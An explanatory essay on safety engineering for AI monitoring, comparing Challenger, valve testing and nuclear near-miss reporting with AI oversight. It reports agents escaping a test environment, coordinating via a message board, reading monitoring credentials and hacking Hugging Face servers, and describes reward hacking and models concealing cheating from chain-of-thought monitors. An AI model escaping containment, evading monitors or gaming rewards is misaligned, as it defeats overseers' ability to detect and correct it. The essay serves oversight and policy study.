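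NASA eventually flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been.

Feynman suggested that the managers might have given their figure to reassure the government and keep the programme funded, or might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. An outsider who saw only the figure couldn't have told which was true, or that the engineers disagreed. Bloomfield and Rushby use *Challenger* as a warning against unjustifiably precise numbers. Engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals in the booster rockets would behave in the cold, while managers relied on estimates that understated the uncertainty.

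*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares *Challenger* with AI and argues that a lack of good statistics is no reason to dismiss a warning. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no data from large trials either, and had to rely on judgement. The essay responds to the objection that such reasoning could rule out almost anything by arguing that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

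### Outside assessors inside AI companies

AI companies have similar reasons to be optimistic about their own products, and outsiders usually see only what the companies publish. Outside testers help, as when Anthropic let Apollo Research test Claude Opus 4.6, but testers who see only the model can't tell whether the company's engineers have doubts about it.

Assessors who worked inside an AI company, with access similar to an employee's, could find out whether there is good reason to believe that a risk is small. But the company might limit what they examined, remove confidential details from their reports or delay publication.

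A favourable report is stronger evidence of safety when the assessors have broad access and can publish what they find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's safety case has a serious flaw. If assessors would find and report such a flaw 80% of the time, a favourable report lowers the probability of a flaw to about 2%. If a narrow scope or redactions reduce their chance of finding and reporting it to 30%, a favourable report lowers the probability only to about 7%. Readers therefore need to know what the assessors could examine and how much the company removed from the report.

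Private assessors would also have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. They would depend on the company they were assessing to give them access. But they could see disagreements like the one between NASA's engineers and managers, which a published safety report might leave out. Baier proposed that trust is sound only if it would survive each side learning what the other was relying on. Assessors could apply a similar test by checking whether the public's reasons for confidence match what people inside the company know.

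### What a machine-checked proof covers

A mathematical proof can reduce the need to trust anyone's motives. If a computer can check the proof step by step, it doesn't matter if its author was careless or even dishonest, because the checker will reject a faulty step. The user has to rely only on the checker and on a correct statement of what the proof is about.

Such proofs have traditionally taken too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Language models that write proofs could reduce that effort.

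Suppose a proof shows that a single-threaded program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof is stronger than any test result because it covers every such input, including those an attacker might search for. But it doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or faults other than memory errors.

A proof needs a complete specification, which a language model lacks, so proofs are more promising for the simple programs around the model, such as one that inspects a calendar agent's emails.

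A proof can't show that the engineers chose the right property to prove. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from software or equipment that failed to match its specification. They trace the failures that have occurred to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a single faulty sensor on each led an automatic system to push the nose down, a hazard that the requirements hadn't properly dealt with. A proof that the software met those requirements would not have prevented the crashes.

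## Monitoring: inspections, alarms and near misses

A safety case describes a plant as it was when the engineers finished their analysis. Afterwards, pipes corrode, staff switch off an alarm that keeps sounding for no reason, and a new manager runs the equipment harder than its designers intended. Monitoring lets operators discover such changes before they cause an accident. In a refinery, it includes pressure gauges, alarms, inspectors who measure the thickness of pipe walls, and tests of emergency equipment that is normally idle. Monitoring records also supply the failure rates used in fault trees, so operators who monitor their equipment badly can't estimate their risks well.

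### Evident and hidden failures

Some failures are evident in normal operation, and others stay hidden. MIRI's reliability engineer illustrates the difference with car tyres. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. A refinery's operators notice when a pump stops, but a valve that should cut off fuel to a furnace in an emergency can stick open for years without affecting production. If the furnace then malfunctions, the stuck valve can turn an expensive shutdown into a deadly fire.

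AI systems can fail in both obvious and hidden ways. A user sees at once that a chatbot has replied in gibberish, but may never find out that it confidently gave the wrong dose of a medicine. The failure is also hidden when a filter stops checking requests in one language, because the conversations carry on as usual.

### How often to test an emergency valve

Suppose an idle valve fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every *T* hours and repair it if necessary. Just after a test, the valve works. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance therefore rises in an almost straight line from zero to λ*T*, and drops back to zero at the next test. An emergency could come at any point in between, so what matters is the average, which is half the final value:

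average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

If a valve has one hidden failure per million hours and engineers test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the average probability that it is broken at any given time is 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.4%. With monthly tests, it is about 0.04%. If an emergency happens once in ten years, the valve will fail in an emergency about once in 2,300 years with yearly tests and once in 27,000 years with monthly ones.

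The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose a monthly test finds only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until engineers take the valve apart every ten years. Those hidden faults alone contribute 0.1 × 0.000001 × 87,600 / 2, or 0.44%, so the valve is slightly less dependable than one with a perfect test once a year. Running the same test every day would barely help, because it would still miss those faults.

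Tests can also put a device out of action. If the valve can't close during a two-hour test, monthly testing makes it unavailable for 0.27% of the time, far more than the 0.04% from hidden faults. With a perfect test, total unavailability is lowest, at 0.2%, when engineers test about every 2,000 hours, or twelve weeks.

An AI company can test a filter far more often, by sending it known harmful requests and checking that it blocks them. Suppose the filter for a service with 2.5 billion queries a day silently stops working. With weekly tests, an average of 8.75 billion queries would go through unfiltered before anyone noticed. If one query in a million is dangerous, 8,750 of those would be. With hourly tests, there would be about 52 dangerous queries. Software doesn't wear out as a valve does, and a filter is most likely to stop working when someone changes it or the model it protects, so the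 company should also test it after every change.

### Learning from accidents that nearly happened

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but had no established way to warn other airlines.

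The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This gives people a reason to reveal errors that nobody else noticed.

Nuclear regulators use near misses to estimate the frequency of accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission looks for precursors, events that could have led to core damage if other things had gone wrong too. Analysts take what actually happened as given, then use an event tree to calculate the remaining chance of core damage. Adding up these chances gives the number of accidents to expect:

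expected accidents = Σ P(accident, given the precursor)

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident. In that time they have 20 events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, and five that each had a 1 in 100 chance. Adding these chances gives 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 expected accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, or about 1 in 14,000 per reactor per year. If we knew only that there had been no accidents, we could conclude from the rule of three that the rate was probably below 1 in 330.

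The Commission's first precursor study, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979. It estimated the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. A few events, including the Three Mile Island accident, accounted for much of the estimated rate.

Near misses also give engineers a chance to fix the cause. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and someone realised what was wrong after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos asking the company to warn other plants. No clear warning reached Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company, and its operators made the same mistake 18 months after the Davis-Besse incident.

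OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports, based on the company's technical account, that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in about late May. The team also saw an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through the network using that message board. The staff on call decided not to stop the test. In the break-in, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

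Investigating those signals might also have revealed a cause. OpenAI later found that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools weren't working, and sometimes received rewards after doing so.

The nuclear calculation works for AI agents in principle. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks and try to leave their test environment 200 times, but the barrier stops them every time. If tests suggest the barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts, the company should expect 0.2 escapes per 10 million tasks, or one per 50 million. But an agent that tries a different route after each failure doesn't face the same 1 in 1,000 chance every time. The company would also have to detect the failed attempts in order to count them.

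Counting near misses is useful only if they have the same causes as the accidents. In 2005 an overfilled tower led to an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas City. The company had treated a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, but preventing slips and falls does nothing to stop a tower from overfilling. Similarly, an AI company that reduces the number of rude replies has learned little about the chance that an agent will break out of its test environment.

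### A million false alarms

Suppose a company receives a billion queries, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so an alarm has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. A language model that judges millions of test replies has the same problem.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use its models, says a flag means that an agent's actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions. It warns that monitoring can also miss problems.

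A company can give the flagged queries to a slower and more careful check. Suppose this keeps 95% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones. If a person then needs five minutes to review each remaining query, the figures are:

| Queries to review | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful | Time for human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in a million | 83 million hours |
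| Flagged by the monitor | 990 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 83,000 hours |
| Also flagged by the second check | 941 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | 910 hours |

Reviewing every alarm from the monitor at $40 an hour would cost $3.3 million per billion queries, while reviewing only those left after the second check would cost about $36,000. At 2.5 billion queries a day, the second check would reduce the number of reviewers the company needs from 26,000 to about 285, assuming eight-hour days.

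However, adding the second check makes the system miss 59 harmful queries instead of 10. How much human review this saves depends on how well the second check classifies queries that the monitor misclassified. If it is a similar model with the same weaknesses, it may reject only 90% of the false alarms, leaving 100,000 for people to review.

The false alarm rate deserves most of the company's attention. Catching 99.9% of harmful queries instead of 99% would add only nine true alarms, while cutting false alarms from 0.1% to 0.01% of harmless queries would remove 900,000 false ones.

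Too many alarms can also hide the important one. In the eleven minutes before a 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms and had no time to work out which mattered. OpenAI's staff had a different problem on June 27, when they investigated a true alarm but underestimated it. People who mostly see false alarms reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

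Reviewers also need time to act. A monitor that reads a conversation afterwards can help a company find a flaw, but it can't undo a bank transfer. OpenAI's guide says its monitor works asynchronously, meaning the agent doesn't wait for its result, although the monitor can stop a conversation if it finds a possible problem. The guide therefore tells developers to keep other safeguards, such as human approval for actions with serious consequences.

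### When training changes what a monitor can see

Monitoring can change an AI model's behaviour if the developer uses the monitor's results in training, whereas a strain gauge doesn't change how a beam behaves. Training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and a model can score well either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every million tasks, and a monitor detects 90 of these cases. The developer then trains the model against the monitor. Afterwards, the monitor detects one case per million tasks and misses another 40. The developer sees failures fall by 99%, when they have actually fallen by only 59%. The monitor now misses 40 of the 41 remaining failures, so the developer can no longer rely on it to find them.

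The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) gave models programming tasks they could cheat on, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. A weaker model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought and looked for cheating. Reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than monitoring only the models' actions, because the models often wrote down their plans to cheat.

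Baker and colleagues then lowered a model's training reward when the monitor found signs of cheating. Mild pressure of this kind made the model more capable and better behaved. Under strong pressure, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing its plan in its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training *The Most Forbidden Technique*, in an essay that quotes OpenAI's recommendation against applying strong pressure to leading models' chains of thought.

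A teacher who drills pupils on the exact exam questions can no longer use the exam to find out what they know. Similarly, a developer that trains a model on a monitoring signal may no longer be able to rely on that signal to detect problems. The developer can instead reward the model for correct results and permitted actions, and use its reasoning only for monitoring. If the reasoning then reveals a bad plan, the developer can't penalise the plan itself and has to find and fix the cause, such as a programming task that the model can pass by cheating.

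Even if a developer keeps the monitor out of the reward calculation, selecting models by the monitor's verdict can have some of the same effect as training against it. Suppose 90 of 100 possible versions of a model misbehave openly, five misbehave covertly and five behave well. If the monitor catches only the open misbehaviour and the developer keeps the first version that passes, that version has a 50% chance of misbehaving covertly, compared with 5% for a version picked at random.

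Companies can also break their own rule by accident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had unintentionally graded chains of thought while training some of its models. It found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that saw an early draft of the findings, welcomed the disclosure in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but worried about what would happen if companies can't reliably prevent such mistakes before they affect several leading models.

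Models may become harder to monitor even without such mistakes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Later training by reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase their control over what they wrote. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but Pachocki and colleagues expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

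OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models become easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. A developer could therefore make a model write more before it acts, though this would take more computing.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how difficult it has become to interpret a fall in alarms. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The company also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, flags would have halved without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including tests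 of whether it stays within its authority, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but the flags alone can't show how large it is.

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Transformer, a publication covering AI, that monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now". A company can also monitor an agent's actions and limit what it can do, but the agent may reach the monitoring equipment itself. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in its systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Safety engineers keep a reactor's protection system separate from its ordinary controls, and AI companies have an even stronger reason to keep monitoring systems separate from the agents they monitor.

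### How OpenAI monitors its own models

In October 2026, in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company described a series of checks on its internal use of AI:

- Activation probes look for warning patterns in the numbers inside the model.
- A model-based reviewer examines what the model has done.
- An investigative agent looks into suspicious cases.
- A further automated investigation follows, and people respond to what it finds.

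This arrangement addresses the base-rate problem by leaving the most resource-intensive checks until last. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic for cases the system missed. It monitors every reward-based training run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. Outside testers had earlier found gaps in the system's coverage.

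AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of sessions with coding agents and could flag a problem within 30 minutes. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that about 1,000 moderate alerts went to human reviewers and that none reached the highest severity level.

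If one session in 30,000 triggered a moderate alert, 30 million sessions would produce 1,000 alerts, which one person could review in about two weeks at five minutes each. If the monitor catches every severe case and finds none in those 30 million sessions, the rule of three puts the rate of severe cases below one in 10 million, with 95% confidence. That upper bound rises to one in a million if the monitor catches only one severe case in ten.

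OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, such as running programs or browsing the web, and says this takes significant computing power. By November it was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The article adds that the Hugging Face incident had shown that isolated test environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

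### Must AI companies report near misses?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

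- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

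An incident that harms no one can count under the law only if it involves deception by a model, so the law covers one narrow class of near misses. If a thief copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the law would not require a report. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI attributes to agents trying to complete security tests, caused no known deaths or injuries. It would probably have qualified only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

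New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered more near misses. Developers would have had to report the escape of a model's weights or the critical failure of a safety control if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law and adopted its narrower definition of an incident.

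Nuclear reporting rules are much broader. American reactor operators must report a condition that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to report that a filter had been off for a week, or that agents had reached the internet from a closed test environment. OpenAI would have had to report what its staff saw in May and June 2026, before the break-in.

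A broader duty could produce thousands of trivial reports, and companies might avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose. Aviation reduces that temptation by protecting people who report their own mistakes. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, which should make companies less reluctant to file them, but it doesn't similarly protect companies from penalties when they report their own violations.

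Companies can also publish near misses voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. A company can use such reports to warn other developers about a fault, as United could have warned TWA. Readers can't tell how common the fault is unless the company also publishes how many sessions it monitored and what share of known test cases the monitor caught. Assessors working inside the company could check both figures.
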